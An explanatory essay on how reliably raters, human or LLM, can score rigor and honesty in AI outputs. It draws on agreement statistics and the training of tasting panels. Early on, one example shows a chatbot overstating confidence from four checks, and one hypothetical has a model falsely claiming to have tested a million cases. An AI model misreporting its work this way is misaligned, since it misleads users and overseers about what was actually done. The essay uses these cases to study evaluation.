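# Can raters reliably tell apart subtle qualities of reasoning in AI outputs?

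## What it means for a rater to be reliable

Developers of AI systems usually find out how well a system reasons by asking a rater to score its outputs. A rater is a person or a language model, and the score can be for overall quality or for a single attribute such as rigor, honesty or clarity. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is how consistently the same output gets the same score, whether from the same rater or a different one. Besides being consistent, the scores must differ where the outputs differ and measure the intended attribute.

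Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether n² + n is even for every whole number n, and gets this answer:

> Yes. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the results are 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are all even. The pattern therefore holds for every whole number, and these checks leave no room for doubt.

The conclusion is true because n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the product of two neighboring whole numbers, one of which must be even. But the answer never gives that argument and instead generalizes from four cases. This is a gap in the reasoning, since the same four checks would also support the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which fails at n = 40, where the result is 41 × 41. The closing claim is also overconfident, since four checks leave plenty of room for doubt.

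A single quality score doesn't show whether a rater can tell apart an answer's usefulness, rigor and honesty. Rigor is the degree to which each step follows from what the argument has already established. Honesty here is the match between what a model states and what it has grounds to believe or has actually done. An answer whose main step doesn't follow, and which overstates what its checks support, falls short on both, though a student who only wanted a yes or a no could reasonably call it good. The model could fix either fault without fixing the other. If it wrote "I checked four cases and expect the pattern to hold, but I have no proof", the answer would be honest but no more rigorous than before. If it gave a full proof and then added "I also tested the first million cases" without having run that test, the answer would be rigorous and dishonest.

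*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) lists the main points at which such ratings enter AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of outputs, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained against the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the choices without a reward model. Safety classifiers are trained on human labels, and many benchmarks use human ratings as the correct answers. Reviewers also read reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. LLM judges (large language models used as raters) now do much of the scoring, and researchers validate them by comparing their verdicts with people's. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the established tests of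 LLM judges still use raw agreement as their main measure. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on training from human feedback give no agreement statistics for the human ratings in their methods sections.

### Five properties that can come apart

Imagine a panel that scores answers for rigor from 1 to 5.

Discrimination is a rater's ability to give different scores to outputs that really differ. Say the panel gives 4 to sound proofs and 1 to hopeless ones, every time and unanimously, but also gives 4 to a proof that leaves out a case. Its scores are fine as far as they go. They miss the small difference, and with subtle flaws the small difference is the whole job. (A rater who gives *every* answer a 4 loses more than discrimination, since a constant score cannot track anything.)

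Repeatability is how closely a rater's scores match when the same rater scores the same output again. It can vary widely. McHugh, in a guide to agreement statistics for medical researchers, cites a study of bone-density X-rays in which the coefficients for a reader's consistency with their own earlier readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. Repeatability is easy to check by including duplicates among the outputs, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did with five repeated questions. Raters can lack repeatability even when they agree with each other and rank the answers correctly. For example, if a whole panel grows stricter at the same rate over a week, an answer that gets a 4 on Monday may get a 3 on Friday, even though the members agree on the scores and the ranking is correct on both days.

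Agreement is how closely different raters' scores match on the same outputs. If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, both see the same differences and both may be perfectly repeatable, but they never give the same score. The first rater shows more severity, a steady tendency to score lower than others. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) includes a medical example in which two neurologists classified the same 149 patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. One put 84 patients in the "certain" class and the other put 44, and they classified only 43 percent of the patients the same way.

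Separation means scoring one attribute without letting another change the score. The best-known failure of separation is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate attributes. Suppose every rater on the panel takes half a point off the rigor score when an answer is rude, and three points off when a step is missing. The raters still agree with each other, and their scores still track rigor fairly closely, but they score a rude version of a proof half a point lower for rigor than a polite version of the same proof.

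Validity is whether a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A panel that scores "rigor" by counting lines is measuring length, even though its raters will tell outputs apart, repeat their own scores and agree with each other, and may keep this score independent of the others on the sheet.

LLM judges show this last failure in practice. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven judges on small edits that changed either a text's substance or only its register, meaning the style of wording. Judges that held steady when only the register changed scored 0.945 on the paper's invariance index but just 0.319 on sensitivity to changes of substance. Sensitivity means little unless one also knows how steady the judge is, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random will also seem to react to real changes. In a related finding, *Reliability without Validity*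 reports that judges with consistent verdicts across repeated runs often have a severe position bias, a preference that depends on where in the prompt an answer appears.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, separates random error, which shrinks as one averages over more raters, from systematic error, which doesn't. Two judges can agree because they share a bias. One can test a judge for position bias by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the judge then prefers a different answer. Nobody has an equally simple test for a shared misunderstanding of what "rigor" means.

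### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and ICC

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. The trouble with it is that raters who use one score most of the time will agree often, whatever they have read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of each score as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

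Take two raters who each flag 10 of 100 outputs for an unsupported step, and who have 4 flags in common.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If raters A and B each flag 10 of 100 outputs for a problem, and 4 of those are flagged by both, they agree on 4 + 84 = 88 outputs, or 88 percent. By chance they would both flag 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. In 84 of the 88 agreements, neither rater saw a problem, and B flagged only 4 of the 10 outputs that A flagged. If each rater had flagged 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.76.

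When flaws are rare, raters can agree almost all the time and still have a kappa near zero. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05 percent of the time on one measure of conversation quality, with a kappa of −0.01. Over 90 percent of the conversations had received the top score. Two groups would get almost exactly this kappa if each marked down about 1.5 percent of the conversations and they never picked the same ones. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the raters were guessing.

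The data contain too few bad conversations to show whether these raters can recognize one. McHugh describes a laboratory study with 94.2 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and advises researchers to report both figures. Subtle flaws in reasoning may be rare, so for them it is better to report the full table of counts than only those two figures.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In its first example, two observers give yes-or-no verdicts on ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095. Alpha works for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and the analyst can choose how much near misses count, as weighted kappa allows for two raters. In another example, with four observers and a five-point scale, alpha is 0.743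 if all mismatches count equally and 0.849 if wider mismatches count more. Counting wider mismatches more makes more sense for a 1-to-5 scale for rigor, since a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters or noise. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of ICC, and the choice between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" matters most here. Two raters who score the same three answers 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5 have a consistency ICC of 1, an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.67, and a percent agreement of zero. The one-point difference between them is harmless if the scores are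 only used to rank answers, but if an answer needs a 4 to pass, it decides whether the second answer passes.

Koo and Li add that a low ICC may just mean the samples were too alike, which is the same problem as with rare flags. They suggest using at least 30 varied samples and at least three raters.

### Why the cut-offs are conventions

The most popular labels for kappa values come from Landis and Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered the labels as an aid to discussing the multiple sclerosis data and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh treats any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. For alpha, ATLAS.ti's software manual *Sample Size and Decision Rules* reports Krippendorff's advice to reject data below 0.667 and in most cases to look for 0.800. The pair with a kappa of 0.33 therefore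 has "fair" agreement by Landis and Koch's labels but inadequate agreement by McHugh's threshold.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that the right threshold depends on what the scores are for. A noisy rating may be good enough for comparing two models over thousands of outputs, where the noise averages out, but useless for deciding whether one output is safe to act on. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how LLMs diagnose students' mistakes in math tutoring, set 0.70 in advance as a benchmark for interpretation and stated that this was not a universal threshold for validity. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, reports proposals to drop fixed thresholds for subjective tasks and instead ask how well repeating the annotation reproduces the result.

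Sample size matters as much as the threshold. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* shows that a coefficient of 0.50, "moderate" on the usual scales, is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a study with ten subjects, two raters and two categories. Even with 100 outputs, the coefficient of 0.33 in the worked case above has a 95 percent interval that includes zero. The standard error formula that McHugh gives puts the interval at about −0.02 to 0.69, or from "poor" to "substantial". Some results are clearly low under any convention, such as the ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 among the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied, but many would get different labels under different conventions.

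### Describing an output and preferring it

All these statistics assume that raters are trying to report the same thing. This is true when they judge whether the third step of an argument follows from the second, but not when they say which answer they like better, because that is a preference rather than a description. If two raters disagree about whether a step follows, at least one of them has made a mistake or is using a different definition. Raters who like different answers can both be right, so a low kappa on that question reflects differences in their tastes.

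Sensory science, which studies how people perceive food, drink and other products, makes this distinction when choosing raters. Trained assessors describe products, and ordinary consumers say what they like. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, call matching tests to people one of the field's central dogmas. Training teaches assessors to set their own preferences aside, which makes them unsuitable for measuring consumer preferences, and a panel of about ten people is too small to represent a market. In *Application of Fat-Tailed Sheep Tail and Backfat to Develop Novel Warthog Cabanossi*, 12 trained judges scored the sausage's aroma, flavor, appearance and texture, and 131 untrained consumers rated how much they liked it. Perfumer & Flavorist (2016) describes a panel of 20 women at the company Quest who never do liking tests, partly because the panel needs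 one clear task.

The rule that consumers should not be asked to describe products is now in dispute. Ares and Varela argue that consumers can do this, at least as a group. In one study of vanilla desserts, most individual consumers could not use the intensity scales to show differences in texture, but their average ratings showed the same differences between samples as a trained panel's did. The rule that trained assessors should not be asked what they like still has wide support.

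The chatbot's answer about n² + n shows why the distinction matters for AI ratings. A student may prefer this confident answer to a cautious one in which a chatbot admits it has no proof, and that preference is good data about what students like. But a developer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the confident answer was more rigorous or more honest.

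## How tasting panels learn to separate attributes

Sensory scientists mainly use descriptive analysis to get people to describe products. About ten people agree on a list of attributes, learn what each one means, and then score every sample on every attribute. Heymann, King and Hopfer call it the gold standard technique of their field in *Classical Descriptive Analysis*. In one of their case studies, 11 panelists trained for five sessions, settled on 12 attributes, and scored six red wines four times each. The procedure is relevant to AI ratings because people often mean different things by the same word, and most of the work is getting panelists to agree on meanings before they score anything.

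### Choosing the panelists

The German Agricultural Society's *Practice guide for sensory panel training* (2017) explains the screening tests in the international standard ISO 8586. In a matching test, candidates taste or smell a set of samples and then match a second set to the first. Anyone who gets less than 80 percent right should not join the panel. In a ranking test, candidates put samples in order of strength, and those who mix up more than one neighboring pair do not qualify. In a description test, candidates earn three points for the right name or the most common association, two for a general term, one for a fitting description that comes only after discussion, and none for silence or a wrong answer.

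Heymann and colleagues doubt that panels need much screening. In over 30 years of training panelists, they have found that essentially anyone who is motivated and turns up on time can become reliable. They cite a study in which screening seemed to make panels worse, perhaps because candidates lost interest before the training began. They do advise screening for specific deficits, such as color blindness when the panel will judge color. They also find expert wine judges, coffee tasters and dairy judges frustrating to train, and often find it easier to train people who are new to the product. Presumably the experts already have settled meanings for the words that the panel has to define afresh.

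### Agreeing on words

In the first session, the panel leader serves two or three samples that differ as much as possible, so that panelists feel they can do the task. Each panelist silently writes down the attributes that distinguish the samples. The main rule is that somebody must be able to make a reference sample for each term that everyone can smell or taste. "Green vegetable" meets this rule, but "yummy" fails because it reports a preference, and the leader discourages "complexity" because nobody could mix a sample of it. A panel rating AI outputs could likewise keep "contains a step that does not follow", since anyone can write an example, but would struggle with "insightful".

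The panelists then read their words aloud and the leader groups them on a board, which takes about an hour. The panel repeats this with other samples, often more alike than the first ones, until it has tried the whole set. Usually from the third session on, the leader and the panel cut the list down. They keep words that nearly everyone used, and they can easily merge synonyms. It is harder to decide whether to keep words that only a few panelists used but that seem to describe a real difference. A long list tires the panel, but a short one may leave out differences that people can taste. MaryAnne Drake's group, working on cheddar cheese, started from 240 terms and kept 27.

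Tasting panels use physical references to check whether members mean the same thing by a word, because discussion alone doesn't reveal it. On one red wine panel, most members smelled blackberry jam and one insisted on violets. When the leader brought out a reference for each, that panelist realized that what he called violets was blackberry jam. In another case, panelists used one word for two different smells. Several agreed that a sample smelled "woody", but when the leader produced a reference made with oak chips, it turned out that some of them had meant the smell of a forest floor. The panel replaced "woody" with "oak" and "mushroom".

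Finding a good reference can take trial and error. A Chardonnay panel tried nine references for apple, and each panelist scored how well each one matched the apple smell they had in mind, from 1 for an exact match to 9 for no relation. Chopped Granny Smith, 12.5 grams in 25 mL of wine, matched best, with a score of 1.5. Eight grams of the same variety in the same amount of wine matched worst, at 6.5.

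References also let outsiders work out what a panel meant. One group described Sauvignon blancs with the word "bourbon", which is puzzling without the reference, hexanol, which smells grassy. Heymann and colleagues accept a purely verbal definition only as a last resort. In one chocolate milk study they recall, a few samples had a fecal smell, and the leader made a reference by scraping the floor of a cow barn. After smelling it once, the panelists decided to rely on words instead. A scoring guide that defines rigor in a sentence, with no examples, relies on a purely verbal definition from the start.

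Before scoring any product, panelists must match reference samples labeled only with three-digit codes to the terms on their list. They repeat this test in the booth before every scoring session. Mistakes are extremely rare after the first few sessions, so the panel leader looks into any sudden drop in accuracy.

In the study of six red wines, 11 of the 12 attributes had a physical reference. The exception was "burning", a prickling sensation in the nose. The wines at first seemed to differ in burning, but no longer did once the analysis allowed for panelists disagreeing about which wines were stronger in an attribute. This happened with no other attribute. One attribute in one study proves little, but the result is what we would expect if the panelists had never agreed on what "burning" meant.

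### Who sets the vocabulary and the scale

Modern descriptive analysis comes from three methods. Jean Caul and coworkers invented the Flavor Profile while studying how monosodium glutamate affects the flavor of food. Herbert Stone, Joel Sidel and others created Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA) in the early 1970s, and Gail Civille and others created the Spectrum method later that decade.

| Method | Vocabulary | Scale | Scoring |
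| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flavor Profile | The panelists and their leader choose it by consensus | A shared scale without numbers | The group agrees on one description |
| QDA | The panelists choose it by consensus | A line that each panelist marks | Each panelist scores alone, several times |
| Spectrum | It comes from an existing lexicon | An absolute scale that comes with the method | Each panelist scores alone |

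A Flavor Profile panel gives a single verdict, which doesn't show how far the panelists differed. QDA panelists still choose their vocabulary as a group, but they no longer give a group verdict, which made statistical analysis possible. They only have to show how the samples differ from each other, so a 6 from one panel need not mean the same as a 6 from another. On an absolute scale, such as Spectrum's, a number is supposed to stand for the same strength whatever the product. *Spectrum™ descriptive analysis method* describes a scale of over 150 points and notes that the method has been used on the smell and sound of car interiors. For AI outputs, a relative scale like QDA's is enough to rank two models, but a pass mark requires an absolute one.

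Heymann and colleagues compare building a vocabulary by consensus to learning a language as a child. Training on a ready-made list, which they call ballot training, is more like learning a language as an adult and usually takes longer. But a study that runs for years with changing panelists may have to use ballot training, and so may a developer who wants to compare this year's ratings of AI outputs with last year's.

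### Practicing the scale and scoring alone

Once panelists know the vocabulary, they practice scoring. In *Feedback calibration*, 16 novices had ten two-hour sessions of basic training and were then split by lottery into two panels. One panel got a conventional debriefing at the end of each session, while the other got immediate feedback as graphs on a screen in the tasting booth. The targets for both were an experienced panel's scores for 20 red wines. This kind of training teaches novices to agree with the experienced panel, so they would also learn any mistakes in its scores.

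The leader then has the panel score some of the products, usually three times each, and checks each panelist's consistency before the real scoring begins. During the real scoring, panelists sit in separate booths, or at least out of one another's sight, and don't talk. Each panelist usually scores each sample three times. About six samples a session is a reasonable rule of thumb, though one study of oral pungency stopped at three, and panelists who only look at or touch the samples can manage 15 or 20. DLG recommends a quiet, odor-free room at about 20°C, with beige, stone white or light gray walls.

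### Keeping one attribute out of another's score

The most direct way to teach people to tell attributes apart is to make samples that vary in only one of them. Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) did this with beer in *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels' Vocabulary Generation*. They made 11 samples by adding flavorings or hop acids to the same Carlsberg pilsner, and served them in black glasses under red light so that panelists would not notice that the samples all looked the same.

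Another way to separate attributes is to remove one. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, tasters tried four supplements with their airways blocked, which removes most of the aroma. With their airways open, they rated three of the supplements sweeter and generally lower in unpleasant attributes such as bitterness, but they rated the fourth more bitter.

The score sheet can also mix attributes up. If panelists notice a difference that the sheet has no scale for, they may record it under another attribute, which sensory scientists call dumping. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, tested this with two imitation drinks, one with only sweetener and the other with sweetener and an aromatic flavor. Panelists rated each drink repeatedly over 90 seconds, either for sweetness alone or for both sweetness and flavor. The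 flavor raised the sweetness ratings in both cases, but more when sweetness was the only scale.

If the flavor had only changed how sweet the drink tasted, adding a second scale should have made no difference to the sweetness ratings. The second scale shrank the effect, so part of the extra "sweetness" was flavor that people had noticed but had no other scale to record, which is called halo dumping. The remaining effect may be a real change in taste, or dumping that the second scale didn't prevent.

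Panelists who had used both scales in an earlier session showed just as much of the effect when they had only one. Earlier practice at rating flavor separately was therefore not enough, and the flavor scale had to be on the sheet at the time. But in one of the studies, panelists rated plain sucrose as less sweet when they also had a flavor scale. Clark and Lawless suggest that people may have split their response between the two scales when all of it belonged on the sweetness scale.

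A rater who finds an answer beautifully written but can only score its rigor is in the same position as the panelists who could only score sweetness.

Dumping may do less harm when the scores only serve to compare products. In *Dumping effects measured in cream cakes*, three groups rated the saltiness of nine cakes that differed in salt and ham. One group had only a saltiness scale, while the others had four or eight scales. The number of scales changed the saltiness ratings, but there was no sign that it changed the differences between cakes. The groups weren't fully comparable, because the 102 people who used the single scale were untrained, whereas the 98 who used more scales had passed a selection test. Dumping did affect a comparison in Clark and Lawless's experiment, where it raised the flavored drink's rating relative to the plain drink's. The risk is greatest when the samples differ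 in the attribute missing from the score sheet.

Too many options cause trouble of their own. In *Characterizing dynamic sensory properties of nonnutritive sweeteners with temporal check-all-that-apply (TCATA)*, about 120 people per experiment ticked attributes from a list of six while tasting sweeteners for 60 seconds. When a sweetener had an unfamiliar side-taste, some people ticked all six. The researchers call this smearing and describe it as the opposite of dumping. Heymann and colleagues' compromise is a short list plus a scale labeled "Other", where panelists name an attribute themselves and score it. (It also helps to placate a panelist whose favorite word didn't make the list.)

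Even a well-designed sheet leaves some overlap, because smell alters taste. *Dynamic Instrumental and Sensory Methods Used to Link Aroma Release*, a review, describes an experiment in which a sardine aroma made weak salt solutions taste saltier and a carrot aroma did not. People may be unaware of such influences. In *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* (van Beilen, Bult and colleagues, 2011), 48 people rated the sweetness of sugar solutions with added odors. A strawberry odor generally raised the ratings most, yet 79 percent of the participants said afterwards that they had not noticed any odor. Sweetness was the only scale, so dumping could have played a part, but people who hadn't noticed an odor are unlikely to have deliberately recorded it as sweetness.

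### What training achieves, and how much panels get

Elgaard and colleagues gave their beers to seven craft-beer drinkers and eight people who did not regularly drink beer. In one task, the panelists picked the strongest attribute in each beer from a list of five (hoppy, malty, sulfury, fruity and bitter). In another, they scored how strong the attributes were. They then had four one-hour training sessions and did both tasks again.

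Before training, the craft drinkers identified the strongly fruity beer 64 percent of the time but the hoppy beers only 14 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Both panels identified more beers correctly after training, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the craft drinkers (p = 0.028, versus p = 0.09 for the non-drinkers). In the scoring task, the two panels' maps of how the beers differed became much more alike after training. The RV coefficient, which is 1 when two maps have the same shape, rose from 0.73 to 0.93.

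Four hours of training brought the panels' results close together, but both panels still made obvious mistakes about what was in the glass. Measuring only agreement would have made the training look better than it was. Some of the improvement may also not be due to training, since no group repeated the tasks without it.

Both panels did comparatively well on the strongly malty beer from the start, but they also called many of the other beers malty. Elgaard and colleagues suspect that panelists defaulted to "malty" for flavors they couldn't identify. They also suggest that hops and malt are hard to learn to tell apart because people nearly always taste them together, in beer. Raters of AI outputs could have the same difficulty separating rigor from polish if most of the careful arguments they see are also well written. Reference samples that pair bad reasoning with good prose, and good reasoning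 with clumsy prose, would serve the same purpose as the spiked beers.

Heymann and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 panelists, or more when the differences are subtle. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) found that almost two thirds of 179 trained panels in recent papers had 8 to 12 members.

Recommended training times range from 10 hours to over 100, but only about a fifth of the papers reported how long their panels trained. Those papers mostly reported up to ten sessions of around an hour and a half, or about 15 hours at most. For 44 percent of the panels, the only information about experience and competence was that the panel was trained. Twelve papers cited earlier studies for the details, but those studies gave few details or cited still older ones. Djekic and colleagues left out two specialist sensory journals because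 their methods sections are better, and they cite an earlier review of descriptive analysis in which fewer than 20 percent of studies omitted the length of training. In a general food science journal, though, the phrase "trained panel" tells readers very little about the training a panel received.

Panelists' performance may depend on what they have practiced on as well as how long they have practiced. *Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* compared five panels, four from food companies and one from a research institute. Experience checking the quality of one product helped panelists tell samples apart more than experience describing a wide variety of products. The researchers take this to support the view that tasters learn mainly by acquiring words and directing their attention, and less by sharpening their senses. The evidence is weak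 because the five panels could differ in many other ways.

### Where the analogy with reasoning breaks down

If tasters do learn mainly through words and attention, that is encouraging for training people to rate arguments, since readers can learn both. But sensory scientists can check ratings against the known contents of a sample. Van Beilen and colleagues' participants gave average sweetness ratings of 29, 42 and 52 out of 100 to solutions with 4, 6 and 8 percent sugar, so the researchers could confirm that ratings rose with the dose. Researchers can't check ratings of rigor this way because they can't add a measured amount of it to a proof.

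A researcher who wants examples that differ in rigor has to construct them, and it is hard to change rigor alone. For example, a short proof that n² + n is always even ends by noting that one of two neighboring whole numbers must be even. Deleting that clause makes the proof less rigorous, but also shorter and perhaps less clear. Some readers wouldn't call it less rigorous, because they would fill in the missing clause without noticing. There is also no unit for comparing the size of this gap with that of an unproved claim in the middle of a longer argument.

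Repeat scoring is also harder for reasoning than for wine. A panelist can taste the same wine three times under three different codes and smell its aroma each time. But a person who has found a flaw in an argument will probably remember it, so their second score is weak evidence of whether they would have found it again. An LLM judge can avoid this problem by starting each reading with no record of earlier ones.

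The largest difference is that tasters perceive an attribute, whereas readers of an argument must also infer whether it is there. A taster can recognize the smell of hexanol without knowing any chemistry, but a reader has to know the subject to check whether a step follows, even with a careful definition of rigor. Someone who has never seen a pattern hold for dozens of cases and then fail may well find the chatbot's four checks convincing. Heymann and colleagues' preference for novices over experts therefore probably doesn't carry over to judging arguments. Novices can learn to score 12 attributes of red wine in five sessions, but they can't learn enough algebra in that time to find a gap in a research proof.

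## How tasting panels are checked

Panelists score each sample several times, so a panel leader can check the panel by working out how much of the variation in scores comes from the samples and how much from the panelists. Many research groups skip this step. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which only 20 percent of the papers used any tool to measure their panel's performance.

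### Splitting a score into parts

For a single attribute, the standard model is:

score = overall mean + panelist + sample + (panelist × sample) + error

The panelist term is how far a panelist's average score lies from the average of all scores, so it measures severity. The sample term is how far a sample's average score lies from that overall average. If the samples really differ and the panel discriminates well, the sample terms will be large compared with the rest of the variation.

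The panelist-by-sample interaction term measures how much panelists disagree about the differences between samples. It is zero if they all see the same differences, however harsh or lenient they are. The error term is the gap between a single score and that panelist's average for the sample, so small errors mean good repeatability.

Suppose a panel leader takes one batch of beer and adds no bittering agent to sample X, one dose to Y and two doses to Z. Three panelists then score each beer twice for bitterness, from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented, and tidier than real ones.)

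| Panelist | X (no dose) | Y (one dose) | Z (two doses) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 7, 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 2, 8 | 10, 4 | 8, 10 | 7 |
| Cleo | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 7 |
| Panel average | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Ana's panelist term is −2, since her average is 4 and the overall mean is 6. Ben's and Cleo's are each +1. The sample terms are −1, 0 and +1. Every score in the table is the sum of the five parts. For example, Ben's first score for X is 2, which is 6 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 3, where the last two terms are the interaction and the error.

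Ana is harsh but sound. She puts the beers in the right order and repeats her scores exactly.

Ben is erratic. His two scores for X are six points apart, and he put the beers in a different wrong order each time. His averages of 5, 7 and 9 are in the right order only by luck. All the error in the table is his, but the model gives a single error figure for the whole panel, so leaders also calculate the error for each panelist.

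Cleo repeats her scores exactly and tells the beers apart every time, but she ranks them in reverse order. Her interaction terms of +3 for X and −3 for Z are the largest in the table. She also distorts the panel's result the most. Z comes out only 2 points more bitter than X with her scores included, compared with 5 points without them.

Analysts usually test whether a panel can tell samples apart by dividing the variation between samples by the variation due to the interaction, because a real difference should hold up from one panelist to the next. Here the ratio of mean squares (sums of squares adjusted for the number of independent comparisons) is 6 to 14, or 0.43. A panel that clearly discriminates would have a ratio well above 1, so an analyst using this test would find no difference between three beers that differ by design.

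The interaction mixes two kinds of disagreement. Panelists may order the samples differently, or they may agree on the order but spread their scores more widely or narrowly. Sipos and colleagues describe a refinement, the mixed assessor model, that separates the two by fitting a line to each panelist's scores against the panel averages. A slope of 1 means the panelist uses the scale as the panel does, and a slope above 1 means a wider spread. A negative slope means the panelist has misunderstood the scale. The slopes here are 3 for Ana, 2 for Ben and −2 for Cleo. Because Cleo's reversal is perfectly regular, the refined model counts all of it as scale use rather than disagreement, and only the minus sign shows that the scores are reversed.

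Sipos and colleagues also point out a flaw in the international standard's advice to compare each panelist with the panel average: the average includes the panelist's own scores, which makes agreement look better than it is. But leaving out Ana's scores doesn't help here, because Ben and Cleo's average is 7 for all three beers, which gives no ranking to compare with hers. Comparing panelists with the panel only works if most of the panel is right. We know that Cleo is the one in error because the leader made the beers.

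### What the panel leader does next

If the beers have to reach a pass mark, the leader should have Ana taste reference samples with agreed scores until she uses the scale as the others do. Otherwise the leader doesn't need to retrain her, because the analysis removes the effect of her severe scoring.

This correction for severity works only if everyone scored the same samples. If Ana had tasted only Z and Ben only X, nobody could tell how much of the difference in their scores came from the beer. The same problem arises when each rater sees a different set of AI outputs.

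The leader should first check that Ben's repeat samples really were the same. Baked goods from different parts of a tray can differ, as can unevenly salted fries, and a panelist who notices the difference will look inconsistent. Ana and Cleo scored their repeats consistently, so the beer probably didn't vary. Ben may be tired, ill or bored, or he may not know what he is looking for. The leader can give him targeted practice and then test him again with a hidden duplicate. *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 3* (Meier, Bongartz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a test with five glasses of tomato juice, two of them identical. One panelist gave the identical glasses nearly the same scores on every attribute, and another rated them very differently. If practice doesn't help Ben, the leader leaves his scores out.

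The panel leader should talk to Cleo, who may have read the scale backwards or scored something that falls as bitterness rises, such as sweetness. The leader should also have her taste the beers again next to a bitter reference. Reversing her scores would be risky until the leader knows why they came out backwards.

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Communication of Assessor and Panel Performance* (2024) covers a similar case, in which a panelist scores an attribute so low that the samples come out in a different order. Under the guide, the panel leader should give that panelist feedback on how to adjust, but keep in mind that an outlier may have noticed something useful. We can rule that out when the samples are beers of known strength, but not when raters are judging an AI system's argument, since a lone dissenter may be the only one who found the flaw.

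Feedback can include the correct answer or only whether the panelist was right. ASTM International recommends immediate feedback during training, when panelists can go back and taste again, but not during data collection, when it can bias later scores. Hearing about every mistake may also discourage panelists from continuing, since even good ones will often be wrong when two products are nearly identical.

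Rewards for good results can backfire too. Some quality panels decide whether a product passes, and if panelists' annual bonuses depend on the results, they may approve everything. ASTM International suggests rewarding panelists for taking part, and removing them only if repeated feedback fails.

### Triangle tests

Scoring requires panelists to notice a difference and express it on a scale. To test only whether they notice it, panel leaders use discrimination tests, which have a right answer. In a triangle test, a panelist gets three samples, two of them the same, and has to pick the odd one out.

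Someone who can't taste any difference will still be right one time in three. In 60 trials, guessing gives about 20 correct answers. Guessers get 26 or more right 6.8 percent of the time and 27 or more right 4.0 percent of the time, so a panel needs at least 27 correct answers to pass at the 5 percent level.

If the panel gets 30 of 60 right, it has passed, but that doesn't mean that panelists noticed the difference half the time. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the correction for guessing:

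share of real detection = (share correct − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Here that is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.25. So tasters detected the difference in about 15 of the 60 trials. They guessed in the other 45, and a third of those guesses were right, which accounts for the remaining 15 correct answers. The figure is better read as the chance of detection on any one trial. Christensen warns against concluding that only a quarter of people can taste the difference, since hardly anyone always detects it or always guesses.

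Small panels often give borderline results. Meier and colleagues work through two triangle tests, one with 8 of 15 answers correct and one with 11 of 21. The share correct is almost the same, at 53 and 52 percent, but the software they used gives p-values of 0.056 and 0.037, so only the larger panel's result is significant at the 0.05 level. That software used a normal approximation, but the exact calculation gives 0.088 and 0.056, so neither result is significant.

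Two samples can differ even if a panel fails to tell them apart in a triangle test. The panel of 15 had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference of the estimated size, according to the software.

### D-prime

In a forced-choice test, tasters compare samples on a named attribute, for example "Which of these two beers is more bitter?" With two samples, a taster who guesses is right half the time, so percentages from this test can't be compared directly with those from a triangle test. Converting both to d-prime puts them on a common scale.

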